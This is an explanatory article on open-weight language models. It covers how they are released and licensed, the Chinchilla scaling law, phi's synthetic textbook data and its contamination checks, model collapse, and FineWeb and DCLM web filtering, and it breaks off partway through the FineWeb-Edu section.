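# Open-weight language models: data quality and quantity, evaluation, and the debate over release

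## Open-weight models and how they are pretrained

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A model consists of these numbers, often billions of them, and a fairly short program that does the arithmetic. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek are well-known examples of open-weight models. People can use a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 or Anthropic's Claude, only through its developer's app or programming interface. The developer can therefore monitor its use, change it or withdraw it, whereas nobody can recall open weights once other people have copied them.

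The current line of open-weight models began with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023. By 2026 such models performed close enough to the best closed ones that businesses used them for everyday work, and governments had begun to argue over them. Much of the research and debate concerns how far well-chosen training data can replace a larger quantity, how to rank the models fairly, and whether publishing weights makes people safer or less safe.

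### What a release contains

Most developers publish on Hugging Face, a hosting site with more than 3 million public models. A typical release includes the weights, a configuration file describing the shape of the network, a tokenizer (which cuts text into pieces for the model), a licence, and a "model card" describing what the model is for and how it scored on tests.

The files can be very large. In October 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* announced a model with 816 billion parameters, which take up 816 gigabytes at one byte each. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that Meta ran it on two linked Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory in total. The model uses only 42 billion of its parameters to process each token, a unit of text roughly three quarters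 of an English word long. This design, called a "mixture of experts", splits the network into many parts and sends each token through a few of them. Each token therefore needs far less arithmetic, although the whole model still has to be held in memory.

Someone who has a model's weights can run it privately, train it further on their own documents, or train it to stop refusing certain requests, but they can't learn from the weights alone what text it was trained on. In the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Nathan Lambert (2026), a researcher who helped build the Olmo models, reserves "open source" for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights, so that others can replicate or study the training. "Fully open" is a less ambiguous term, because companies often call any downloadable model "open source". Olmo and Hugging Face's SmolLM are fully open. Nvidia's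 Nemotron models fall in between, because much of their training data is published, but not all of it.

Few prominent models are fully open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the standard of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the formal definition of open source. None supplied the account of its training data that the standard requires. Anyone studying how data affects a model therefore has to rely on a few fully open projects or on what companies choose to disclose.

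### The main families and their makers

| Family | Maker | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba (China) | Models of nearly every size; the most downloaded and most adapted family |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek (China) | Best known for very large models; heavy use through hosting services |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI (China) | Very large models; Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 |
| GLM | Zhipu AI, or Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.2 in June 2026, GLM-5.3 in August |
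| Llama and Muse | Meta (US) | Llama 4 in April 2025; Muse Spark Open in October 2026 |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI (US) | Open-weight models of August 2025, apart from the closed GPT line |
| Gemma | Google (US) | Google's open line, now at Gemma 4 |
| Mistral | Mistral AI (France) | The main European family |
| Nemotron | Nvidia (US) | Released with much of its training data |
| Olmo | Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2 (US) | Fully open, built for research |
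| Ergo | Amazon (US) | Released on 1 December 2026 |

A company that gives away an expensive model usually has something else to sell. Lambert's lecture lists the wish to "commoditize their complements" as one motive. When the things customers need alongside a product become cheap, they buy more of the product. Nvidia, which sells the chips that models run on, is the clearest example. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese account of Hugging Face's summer report, Nvidia and its rival AMD each posted more than 200 new model repositories in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other company. Much of this output was tuned to the companies' own hardware, so it also served to demonstrate their chips.

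Lambert also names less commercial motives: scientific progress, the fear that a few firms will control a powerful technology, and an older belief that people should be free to run and change their own software. Ai2's work on Olmo fits the scientific motive. National rivalry is now a motive as well. The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026) that Amazon pitched Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models.

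Meta has switched between open and closed releases. It built much of the early open-weight ecosystem with Llama, then launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. Six months afterwards, it published the weights of a later version. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, called that version the strongest American open model "by quite some margin", though still behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Meta kept its newest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, closed.

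It is hard to establish how widely people use each model family because published download counts don't all measure the same thing. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models and counted 942 million downloads for Alibaba's Qwen by March 2026, against 476 million for Llama. Fortune (2026) reported more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's models in six months. Lambert and Brand filtered out suspicious spikes from their earlier data and excluded image generators and other models that do not write text, while Alibaba has published more than 460 models of many kinds.

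Even a careful count of downloads is a rough guide to how much a model is used. Hugging Face records a download whenever a program requests a model's files, so an automated software test that runs every hour adds 24 downloads a day, while a company that copies a model once and serves a million customers from its own machines adds one. Small models benefit most from this way of counting. Six small Qwen3 models drew 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all the models from Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined.

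Derivatives, which are models that other people make by further training or adapting an existing one, are better evidence that the weights were used. Qwen leads here too. Lambert and Brand found that it was the base for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports, in *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), that Hugging Face put the total number of Qwen derivatives at more than 170,000 in its own fall report, Reynolds (2026), *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, published on 30 November. Researchers also rely on open weights. In the latest round of papers at three leading machine-learning conferences, three times as many used only open-weight models as used only closed ones.

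Open-weight models rank differently when measured by traffic. In January 2026, DeepSeek handled 31% of the tokens sent to leading open models through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Meta's share had fallen from 37% to zero in a year. At Vercel, which runs a similar service, open-weight models rose from 7% of token traffic in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). These percentages probably overstate the open share of all AI use, because the services attract developers who compare models and don't count people who use ChatGPT directly.

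The Chinese lead also looks smaller when model size is taken into account. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with a target for models of similar size and age. The larger gpt-oss model and Nemotron 3 Super reached 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fell well short of theirs. American developers released few strong models of that size, but those few were downloaded heavily.

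### Licences

A licence sets out what a downloader may lawfully do with the weights. The main permissive licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, let anyone use, modify, sell and redistribute a model as long as the licence notice stays with it. Apache 2.0 also grants rights to any patents involved. DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 use MIT, while Qwen, gpt-oss and Gemma 4 use Apache 2.0. RedMonk (2026) found that Apache was about two and a half times as common on Hugging Face as MIT, the next most common licence.

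Custom licences add conditions, most often a revenue threshold. Kimi K3's licence requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, set a threshold of $20 million a year for its M3. GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review of companies above $10 billion, a condition absent from the licence of its predecessor, released two months earlier. The smaller thresholds let developers seek a share of the income from hosting companies, which could otherwise sell a model's output without paying the developer that trained it.

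Muse Spark Open combines most of the restrictions now in use. Products built on it must display a "Built with" label, and users must accept a policy that rules out military and critical-infrastructure uses. Sources disagree about its revenue threshold. Riley describes it as $20 million over twelve months, for companies that sell the model as a hosted service, while Lambert's article puts it at $20 million a month across the whole business. The terms also cover the model's outputs, and Lambert points out that this leaves it unclear whether a developer may safely use those outputs as synthetic data (model-written text for training another model).

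Conditions of this kind keep a model from meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, which forbids discrimination against particular people or fields of work. Some Kimi and Mistral models carry a "Modified MIT License", but RedMonk notes that, despite the name, the modifications leave them neither MIT nor open source. Google switched to an open-source licence, Apache 2.0, with Gemma 4, dropping the terms that had let it remotely restrict use of the first three generations.

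In practice, the restrictions may limit companies less than they appear to. Courts have hardly tested them, few companies ever displayed the labels, and Lambert expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations. A large company's lawyers may still prefer a model whose terms they already know.

### From web page to next-token prediction

Developers make nearly all open-weight models in the same way, whatever the licence. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, teaches a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason, use tools and refuse some requests.

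Pretraining text comes mostly from the web. A crawler follows links from page to page and saves what it finds, and the non-profit Common Crawl publishes such collections for anyone to use. Developers first extract the readable text from each page's code, discarding menus, scripts and advertisements. They then use rules or classifiers to sort pages by language and remove spam, and they remove duplicates, because the same article may appear on hundreds of sites. They usually add books, scientific papers and computer code. Because each step involves a choice about what to keep, two teams that start from the same crawl can end up with very different datasets.

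The tokenizer then turns the text into numbers. A common way to build its vocabulary starts with single bytes and merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. This is repeated many thousands of times, until frequent words have their own token and rare words take several. Each token has a number, so the dataset becomes one long sequence of numbers.

During training, the model reads a sequence of tokens and, at each position, assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The penalty at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The average penalty is called the loss. After each batch of text, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly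 to lower it. A large training run repeats this over trillions of tokens. People don't have to label the data, because the text itself contains the correct next tokens.

### The Chinchilla law

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied the choice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the results:

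L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss the formula predicts.
- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is never wholly predictable.
- A and a set how much loss comes from the model being too small, and how quickly that part shrinks as N grows.
- B and b do the same for having too little data.

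The compute needed for training depends on both N and D. Developers measure it in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, which is 2 FLOPs. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about 4 more. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × N × D. For a mixture of experts, N is the number of active parameters.

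Hoffmann and colleagues then asked which number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) give the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. They found that the two should grow at about the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter in practice. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on about a fifth as much text, using roughly the same compute.

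Under the rule, a model with 1 trillion parameters, all of them active, would need 20 trillion tokens. Training it would take 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26, FLOPs. A computing cluster that sustains 10^19 operations a second would need about 139 days.

The formula also predicts the loss that a model trained with that compute would reach. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, refitted it in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024) because the constants first published did not agree well with the 20-to-1 rule. They found E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. With these values, the trillion-parameter model's limited size adds 0.032 to its loss and its limited data adds 0.028, for a total of about 1.878. Both reducible parts are already small compared with E. However, this is a long extrapolation, because the model in the example has about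 sixty times as many parameters as the largest in the original experiments.

### Training past the optimum

Developers now routinely train models on far more tokens than the rule of 20 per parameter suggests. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the rule gives 160 billion tokens, but Meta trained the Llama 3 model of that size, released in April 2024, on about 15 trillion, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

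The rule minimises training compute but leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Running a model takes about 2 FLOPs per active parameter for every token it reads or writes, so a model half the size needs half the compute per token. Under Besiroglu's constants, a model with 500 billion parameters could reach the same loss of 1.878 as in the example above if it trained on about 55 trillion tokens. Training would take 1.65 × 10^26 FLOPs, 38% more than before, but each token of use would save 10^12 FLOPs. The savings would offset the extra training compute after about 45 trillion tokens, a total that a popular model can exceed.

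When a model's weights are open, most of the saving from making it small goes to its users, because they supply the computers. A developer that wants many users still has good reason to make the model small, because more people can run a small one. Models under 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked.

Training this way uses up text quickly, which makes a simplification in the formula more important. D only counts tokens, so a token from a physics textbook adds as much as one from a page of spam, and the formula treats every token as new. The constants A, B and E are specific to the mix of text that DeepMind used and would differ for another mix. The loss measures how well a model predicts a certain kind of text, which may be a poor guide to how well it solves a mathematics problem. If models learn much more from some tokens than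 from others, a developer with a better dataset could match a competitor with more compute, and the formula could not predict this because it has no term for quality.

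## Phi: small models trained on textbook-style data

The best-known evidence that better data can substitute for more data comes from phi, a family of small open-weight models from Microsoft Research. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first, phi-1, which writes short Python programs. It has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on a dataset of about 7 billion tokens, when most competing models were trained on hundreds of billions. It beat nearly all of them on two standard coding tests, and "quality over quantity" became a slogan among people who train models.

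### What phi-1 learned from

The team thought that most public code teaches programming badly. Many files make no sense without other files, and many do nothing except set constants or lay out menus. They built their own dataset from three sources:

- About 6 billion tokens of filtered code. GPT-4 rated some 100,000 files by their educational value to a beginner, and a classifier trained on those ratings then picked files from two public collections totalling 35 billion tokens.
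- Just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks, which GPT-3.5 wrote.
- About 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions, also from GPT-3.5.

A model given the same prompt many times tends to write much the same textbook, so the team varied the textbooks' topics and intended readers, and the function names in the exercises.

Phi-1 trained for about eight passes over the first two sources, or 50 billion tokens in all, and then briefly on the exercises. Training took about four days on eight Nvidia A100 chips. By the 6 × N × D rule, pretraining used roughly 4 × 10^20 FLOPs.

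HumanEval tests a model on 164 short Python functions. The model writes each function from a description, and its code has to pass a set of automatic checks. MBPP ("Mostly Basic Python Programs") sets similar entry-level tasks. On its first attempt at each problem, phi-1 solved 50.6% of HumanEval and 55.5% of MBPP. StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters and about 240 times phi-1's training compute, scored 33.6% and 52.7%. Google's PaLM-Coder, with 540 billion parameters, scored 35.9% and 47.0%. In the team's comparison, only GPT-4 (67%) and WizardCoder (57.3%) did better on HumanEval.

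Most of the gain came from the exercises, the smallest source of data. A 350-million-parameter version scored 12.2% on HumanEval after training on 200 billion tokens of unfiltered code. Filtering the code raised the score to 17.7% with less than half the training, and adding the textbooks raised it to 20.1%. The exercises then raised it to 45%, and raised the full-sized model's score from 29% to 51%.

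### From billions of tokens to trillions

Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, tried the same approach on common sense and general knowledge. They chose 20,000 topics for phi-1.5 and generated about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like material. They also trained a model with the same architecture only on filtered web text and code, which makes the study a better test of synthetic data than phi-1 was. On WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, the web-only model scored 60.4% and phi-1.5 scored 73.4%. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, the web-only model scored under 3%, while phi-1.5 reached 40.2% by writing code to find the answers. A third model, trained on both kinds of text, reached 44.6%.

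Later models needed far more text. The figures below come from *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) and *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024). The token counts include repeated passes over the data.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Tokens seen in pretraining | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | 2023 | 1.3 billion | 50 billion | about 40 |
| phi-1.5 | 2023 | 1.3 billion | 150 billion | about 115 |
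| phi-3-mini | 2024 | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | about 870 |
| phi-3-medium | 2024 | 14 billion | 4.8 trillion | about 340 |
| phi-4 | 2024 | 14 billion | about 10 trillion | about 700 |

Phi-4 was trained on 200 times as many tokens as phi-1 and used about 2,000 times the compute, slightly more than Llama 3 8B. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), training took 21 days on 1,920 of Nvidia's faster H100 chips. By then Microsoft was pursuing both data quality and quantity, and only the first two Phi models are real examples of quality replacing quantity.

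Some token counts for the newest phi models are small again because they cover only the later stages of training and leave out the ten trillion tokens used to train phi-4 itself. In April 2025, Microsoft announced a group of reasoning models based on phi-4. VentureBeat reported that one of them, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, was trained on 16 billion tokens, and that Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, a later model that also reads images, was trained on about 200 billion.

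### Did phi practise for the tests?

High scores mean less if a model saw the questions, or close copies, in training, a problem known as contamination. This was an obvious concern with phi-1 because its training exercises had the same format as HumanEval (a function's description followed by code to complete) and Microsoft kept some details of how it generated them secret.

Gunasekar and colleagues checked the training exercises for contamination from HumanEval. A search for shared runs of 13 words found four matches, all false alarms. The team then deleted every exercise whose code resembled a HumanEval solution and retrained the model. With 354,000 of the 880,000 exercises removed, it still scored 45.1%, against 41.5% for StarCoder with a helpful prompt.

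The same experiment suggests that phi-1's large lead on HumanEval depended on practice at problems of the same type. On the 116 HumanEval problems that resembled at least one of the original exercises, phi-1 solved 59.5% and StarCoder 45.7%. On the other 48, phi-1 solved 29.2% and StarCoder 31.2%. A separate team at Microsoft wrote 50 unusual problems, and GPT-4 graded the answers. Gunasekar and colleagues describe phi-1's score on these as significantly higher than StarCoder's, but their table gives 52% for phi-1 and 51% for StarCoder. Matching a model twelve times its size was still a considerable achievement.

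The most careful outside check on later phi models is GSM1k, a newly written counterpart to GSM8K. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned it at the data-labelling company Scale AI for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Human writers looked at three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps, without using language models. Other workers solved each problem independently, and the team discarded problems with conflicting answers. The team also matched the size of the answers to those in GSM8K, which left 1,205 of the initial 2,108 problems.

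The comparison is meaningful only if the two tests are equally hard. People asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five succeeded 22% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes they solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems, so GSM1k was, if anything, slightly easier. A model that did worse on GSM1k was therefore probably overfitted to GSM8K.

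Zhang and colleagues ran each model with two prompts. The table gives the fall in percentage points from GSM8K to GSM1k, and a negative number means the model did better on the new problems. The labels 4K and 128K refer to how many thousand tokens a version can take in at once.

| Model | GSM1k score, standard prompt | Fall, standard prompt | Fall, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 27.4% | 5.1 | 5.0 |
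| phi-2 | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| phi-3-mini (4K) | 74.8% | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| phi-3-mini (128K) | 74.6% | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| phi-3-medium (4K) | 85.4% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| phi-3-medium (128K) | 82.5% | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 55.7% | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

Each of these gaps has a standard error of roughly 1 to 2 points, so a small gap for any one model means little. The pattern across the family is more convincing, because all six phi models scored lower on the new problems with the first prompt, and five did with the second. Several other small open models dropped as much or more, while the leading closed models barely dropped. The phi models' drops are still small relative to their scores. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, solved about half of the new problems,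 close to the 54% that Llama 2 solved with 70 billion.

Leaked questions probably explain only part of the drop. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K, since a model assigns a high probability to text it has memorised. This probability correlated only loosely with the size of the drop (rank correlation 0.36). One model with a large drop showed little sign of memorisation, and the Llemma models, whose published training data contained a few GSM8K questions, showed almost no drop. A developer can also fit a model to a test by collecting training data that resembles it, or by keeping whichever version scores best.

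Some evidence is in phi's favour. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) changed the numbers in GSM8K questions and found that phi-3-mini made slightly fewer logical errors on the altered versions, while Gemma 2 2B's rate of such errors rose by 6 points. This suggests that phi-3-mini had not simply memorised answers, though a model trained too heavily on this style of question would pass too. Abdin and colleagues responded to the suspicion by testing phi-4 on the November 2024 American high-school mathematics contests, which took place after they had finished collecting data. It outscored much larger models, including leading closed ones. The comparison left out models that reason at length before answering, such as Alibaba's QwQ, which scored 124.5 out of 150 but cost about ten times as much to run. Together, these checks suggest that phi's benchmark scores were somewhat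 inflated but mostly reflected real ability.

### A stronger model wrote the textbooks

Phi-1's low training cost excludes the cost of GPT-3.5, which wrote its synthetic textbooks and exercises. The team's comparison table lists GPT-3.5 at 175 billion parameters. If that is right, generating the 1.2 billion tokens of text took about 4 × 10^20 FLOPs, as much as phi-1's own pretraining. Training GPT-3.5 took far more. A small developer can rent an existing model for much less than it cost to train, so the method does save them money. Phi-1 is weaker evidence that the field as a whole could have reached the same abilities without large training runs.

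Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Abdin and colleagues concede that the earlier phi models largely distilled GPT-4, but they argue that phi-4 went further because it outscored its teacher, GPT-4o, on two hard tests. Phi-4 scored 56.1% to GPT-4o's 50.6% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 80.4% to 74.6% on competition mathematics.

A student model can outperform its teacher if the teacher's mistakes are filtered out of the training data. For phi-4, the team generated several answers to each question and kept the most common one. They dropped questions as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or unclear if the answers varied widely. They also ran generated code to see whether it worked. These checks add information that the teacher's first attempt lacked, but they work best where answers are easy to verify. GPT-4o, the teacher,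 still scored higher than phi-4 on broader tests of knowledge and on following instructions.

The Phi models continued to depend on stronger models after phi-4. The Decoder reported that Phi-4-reasoning was trained on worked solutions by OpenAI's o3-mini. Developers of closed models have since disputed others' right to train on their outputs.

### Good at reasoning, weak on facts

The phi models are weak at factual recall relative to their general ability. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, phi-3-mini scored 68.8% and the larger Mistral 7B scored 61.7%. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, phi-3-mini scored 64.0% and Mistral 7B scored 75.2%.

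The gaps in Phi-3's factual knowledge were partly deliberate. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* explains that a small model has limited capacity, so the team removed pages such as those giving the result of a particular Premier League match to leave more capacity for reasoning. The report suggests connecting the model to a search engine to supply the missing facts.

Abdin and colleagues measured the trade-off by training a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic data alone. It scored 12.1 points higher than phi-3-medium on HumanEval and 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA. When rewritten web pages made up half of the data, the TriviaQA gap shrank to 7.7 points. Because of these results, the team put ordinary web text back into phi-4's mixture, at 15% of the training tokens. Phi-4 may still invent a biography when asked about a made-up person.

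The models are also narrow in other ways. Phi-1 worked only in Python, and its performance dropped sharply when a request contained grammatical mistakes. The phi-3 models worked mostly in English. Phi-4 often fails to follow exact formatting instructions, and its developers attribute this partly to training data that favoured questions and reasoning. The claim in the title "Textbooks Are All You Need" therefore holds best for skills that textbooks teach and for the tests that measure those skills.

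### Writing new text or rephrasing old text

Phi's textbooks are one kind of synthetic data. A model writes them from little more than a topic, so their content comes mostly from what that model learned in training. The main alternative is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites an existing web page, keeping its facts but changing the wording, perhaps to the style of an encyclopedia or to questions and answers.

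Abdin and colleagues give two reasons why such text might be easier to learn from. First, people often write the answer to a maths problem before the explanation, so a model learning to predict the next token has to predict the answer without the reasoning. Generated solutions give the reasoning first. Second, a model may not use a fact in a chat if the fact appears only in web forums, because forum posts and chat replies look so different. Rewriting the fact as a chat reply makes it easier for the model to use there.

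The largest controlled comparison of the two methods is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, a 2025 Meta study by Kang, Ardalani and colleagues. They trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on mixtures of web text, rephrased text and synthetic textbooks, and measured the loss on ordinary English text. At larger data budgets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text needed only a fifth to a tenth as much training to reach the same loss as models trained on web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. A mixture with one third textbooks achieved a lower loss than web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds textbooks never did.

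The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. Larger models tolerated less synthetic text than small ones, and generators with more than about 8 billion parameters didn't reliably produce better data.

Phi-4 used much more than this, with 40% synthetic text and another 15% rewritten web pages. Differences in method help reconcile the two results. Kang and colleagues left code and mathematics, where phi gained most, out of their loss measure. They also generated their textbooks with a fairly weak 7-billion-parameter model, without phi-4's elaborate checking. Their web text was unfiltered, so some of the benefit of rephrasing may come from cleaning up bad pages, which a filter could do with less computation.

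*BeyondWeb* (2025) made a harder comparison, testing its own synthetic dataset against another, Nvidia's Nemotron-Synth. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, its models scored 3.1 points higher at 1 billion parameters, 2.0 at 3 billion and 2.6 at 8 billion. DatologyAI, the company behind the work, sells data curation, so it had a commercial interest in the result. If the gains hold up, how a team generates its text matters as well as how much of it goes into the mixture. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) similarly found that textbooks make better training data when organised as whole books.

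### Model collapse

Training on model output can also make a model worse. If each new model learns only from the previous one's output, rare material gradually disappears, an effect researchers call model collapse.

Suppose a fact appears in one of every million documents, and a model trained on them learns it. The model then generates a million new documents, each with a one-in-a-million chance of mentioning the fact. There is a 37% chance that none of them does. In that case, a second model trained only on those documents could not learn the fact, and neither could any model trained only on the second model's output. Unusual words, styles and opinions can disappear in the same way. Real models probably lose them faster because they overuse common phrasings, which is why the phi-1 team had to work hard for variety.

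The danger is greatest when synthetic text replaces human text entirely. Keeping the original documents in the training set also keeps the rare facts they contain. Rephrasing offers some protection too, since each new document starts from a real one. Consistent with this, Kang and colleagues found no sign of degradation from rephrased text at the scales they studied, while mixtures containing textbooks showed patterns that the theory of collapse predicts.

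Human text matters for quality as well as variety. Abdin and colleagues found that small errors in the source passages could badly damage the synthetic documents built on them, and that phi-4 learned substantially more from questions written by people than from generated ones. They therefore collected tens of millions of human-written problems and solutions.

Kang and colleagues tested only a single round, in which one model generates text and another trains on it. As more of the web comes from language models, anyone who trains on a new crawl adds another round, often without knowing which pages a model generated. There is still little evidence from realistic training runs about what happens after many rounds.

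## FineWeb-Edu and DCLM: what filtering the web achieves at a fixed budget

Microsoft trained its phi models on filtered web pages as well as generated textbooks, but it didn't publish the filtered text. In June 2024, two projects described open versions of this filtering. Hugging Face built FineWeb and its educational subset, FineWeb-Edu. Researchers at 23 institutions, including the University of Washington and Apple, built DataComp for Language Models, or DCLM. Both teams started from Common Crawl and published their data and code. Both found that models trained on the best tenth of already cleaned web text scored higher than models trained on the same number of tokens drawn from all of it.

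### Changing only the data

When a developer reports that new data improved its model, outsiders usually can't tell how much the data contributed, because the model's design and the length of training changed too. In a controlled experiment, researchers train models of the same design on the same number of tokens from different datasets, then compare their scores.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) compares versions of its data by training models with 1.7 billion parameters on them. The team trained each model on about 28 billion tokens for most comparisons and 350 billion for the main ones. They trained two models on each version, with different random samples and starting weights, and averaged the scores to reduce the effect of chance. They chose eight benchmarks on which models this small beat random guessing and improve steadily during training.

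*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) turned this kind of experiment into a contest. Entrants receive the same raw text and training code, choose which documents to keep, train a model and test it on 53 tasks. A second track lets them add text from other sources. The contest has five scales, from a 412-million-parameter model that takes 26 hours to train on one Nvidia H100 chip to a 6.9-billion-parameter model that takes 7,300 hours. Small experiments are useful only if the datasets that score best in them also score best at larger scales, and here they mostly did. Across ten datasets, scores at the smallest scale had a correlation of 0.84 with scores for 7-billion-parameter models, and at the next scale the correlation was 0.96.

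The contest favours strict filters because, at every scale, the raw text contains about 57 times as many tokens as the model trains on. An entrant can therefore discard 98% of the text without having to repeat any. A developer with enough compute to train on the whole web has no such surplus, and *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that unfiltered text produces better models than filtered text if training goes on long enough.

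### From raw pages to clean text

Both teams borrowed rules from RefinedWeb, an earlier dataset made for the Falcon models. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) had shown that models trained only on well-filtered web pages could match the GPT-3 series, without the curated sources that developers usually added. The table follows FineWeb through its processing steps, starting from 96 Common Crawl snapshots.

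| Step | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| Text extraction, adult-site blocklist, English check, basic rules | 36 trillion |
| Removal of near-duplicates within each snapshot | 20 trillion |
| Further rules on punctuation, repetition and line length | 15 trillion (FineWeb) |
| Educational classifier | 1.3 trillion (FineWeb-Edu) |

Common Crawl supplies ready-made text for each page, but this text includes many menus and other boilerplate. Both teams got better models by extracting the text again from the original page code. Li and colleagues measured the improvement with Core, an average score over 22 tasks where 0 means random guessing and 100 means perfect. Models trained on the ready-made text scored 20.7, and models trained on the output of two extraction programs scored 24.1 and 24.5. The team chose the program that scored 24.1 because it ran eight times as fast as the other.

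The FineWeb pipeline then kept pages that a small language classifier scored at least 0.65 for English, and used basic rules to remove pages with obvious faults such as heavy repetition.

Duplicates are harder to remove, because copies of a page are rarely identical. Both teams tested MinHash, which finds near-copies without comparing every pair of pages. The program breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words, turns each run into a number with a fixed formula called a hash function, and records the smallest number. The chance that two pages have the same smallest number equals the share of runs they have in common. FineWeb repeats this with 112 hash functions, arranged in 14 groups of 8, and treats two pages as copies if all eight smallest numbers match in at least one group. If the pages share a fraction s of their runs, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − s^8)^14, which is 5% when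 s is 0.5, 77% when s is 0.75 and over 99.9% when s is 0.9.

Removing more duplicates did not always help. Penedo and colleagues first removed them across all 96 snapshots, working back from the newest. This left 4 trillion tokens, but a model trained on them was barely better than one trained with the duplicates still in. The oldest snapshots lost up to 90% of their text, because a page survived only if no later snapshot held a near-copy. A model trained on the text deleted from a 2013 snapshot did better than one trained on the text that survived, which had more advertisements and lists of keywords. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot matched the performance of RefinedWeb. The team suspects that most of the benefit comes from removing pages with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing the last few dozen copies of a page can do harm.

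The failed attempt left the team with a better and a worse version of the same crawl. To design new rules, they compared more than 50 statistics between the two versions and looked for thresholds that separated them. One resulting rule drops a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation. This rule removed 10% of tokens, whereas an older rule from Google's C4 dataset, which deletes every line without final punctuation, removed about 30%. Together with rules on repeated and very short lines, the new rule removed 22% of tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

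### FineWeb-Edu: a language model as grader

To find educational pages, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B grade 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5, adding points as a page met successive criteria. They prompted the model to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't favour the abstracts of scientific papers.

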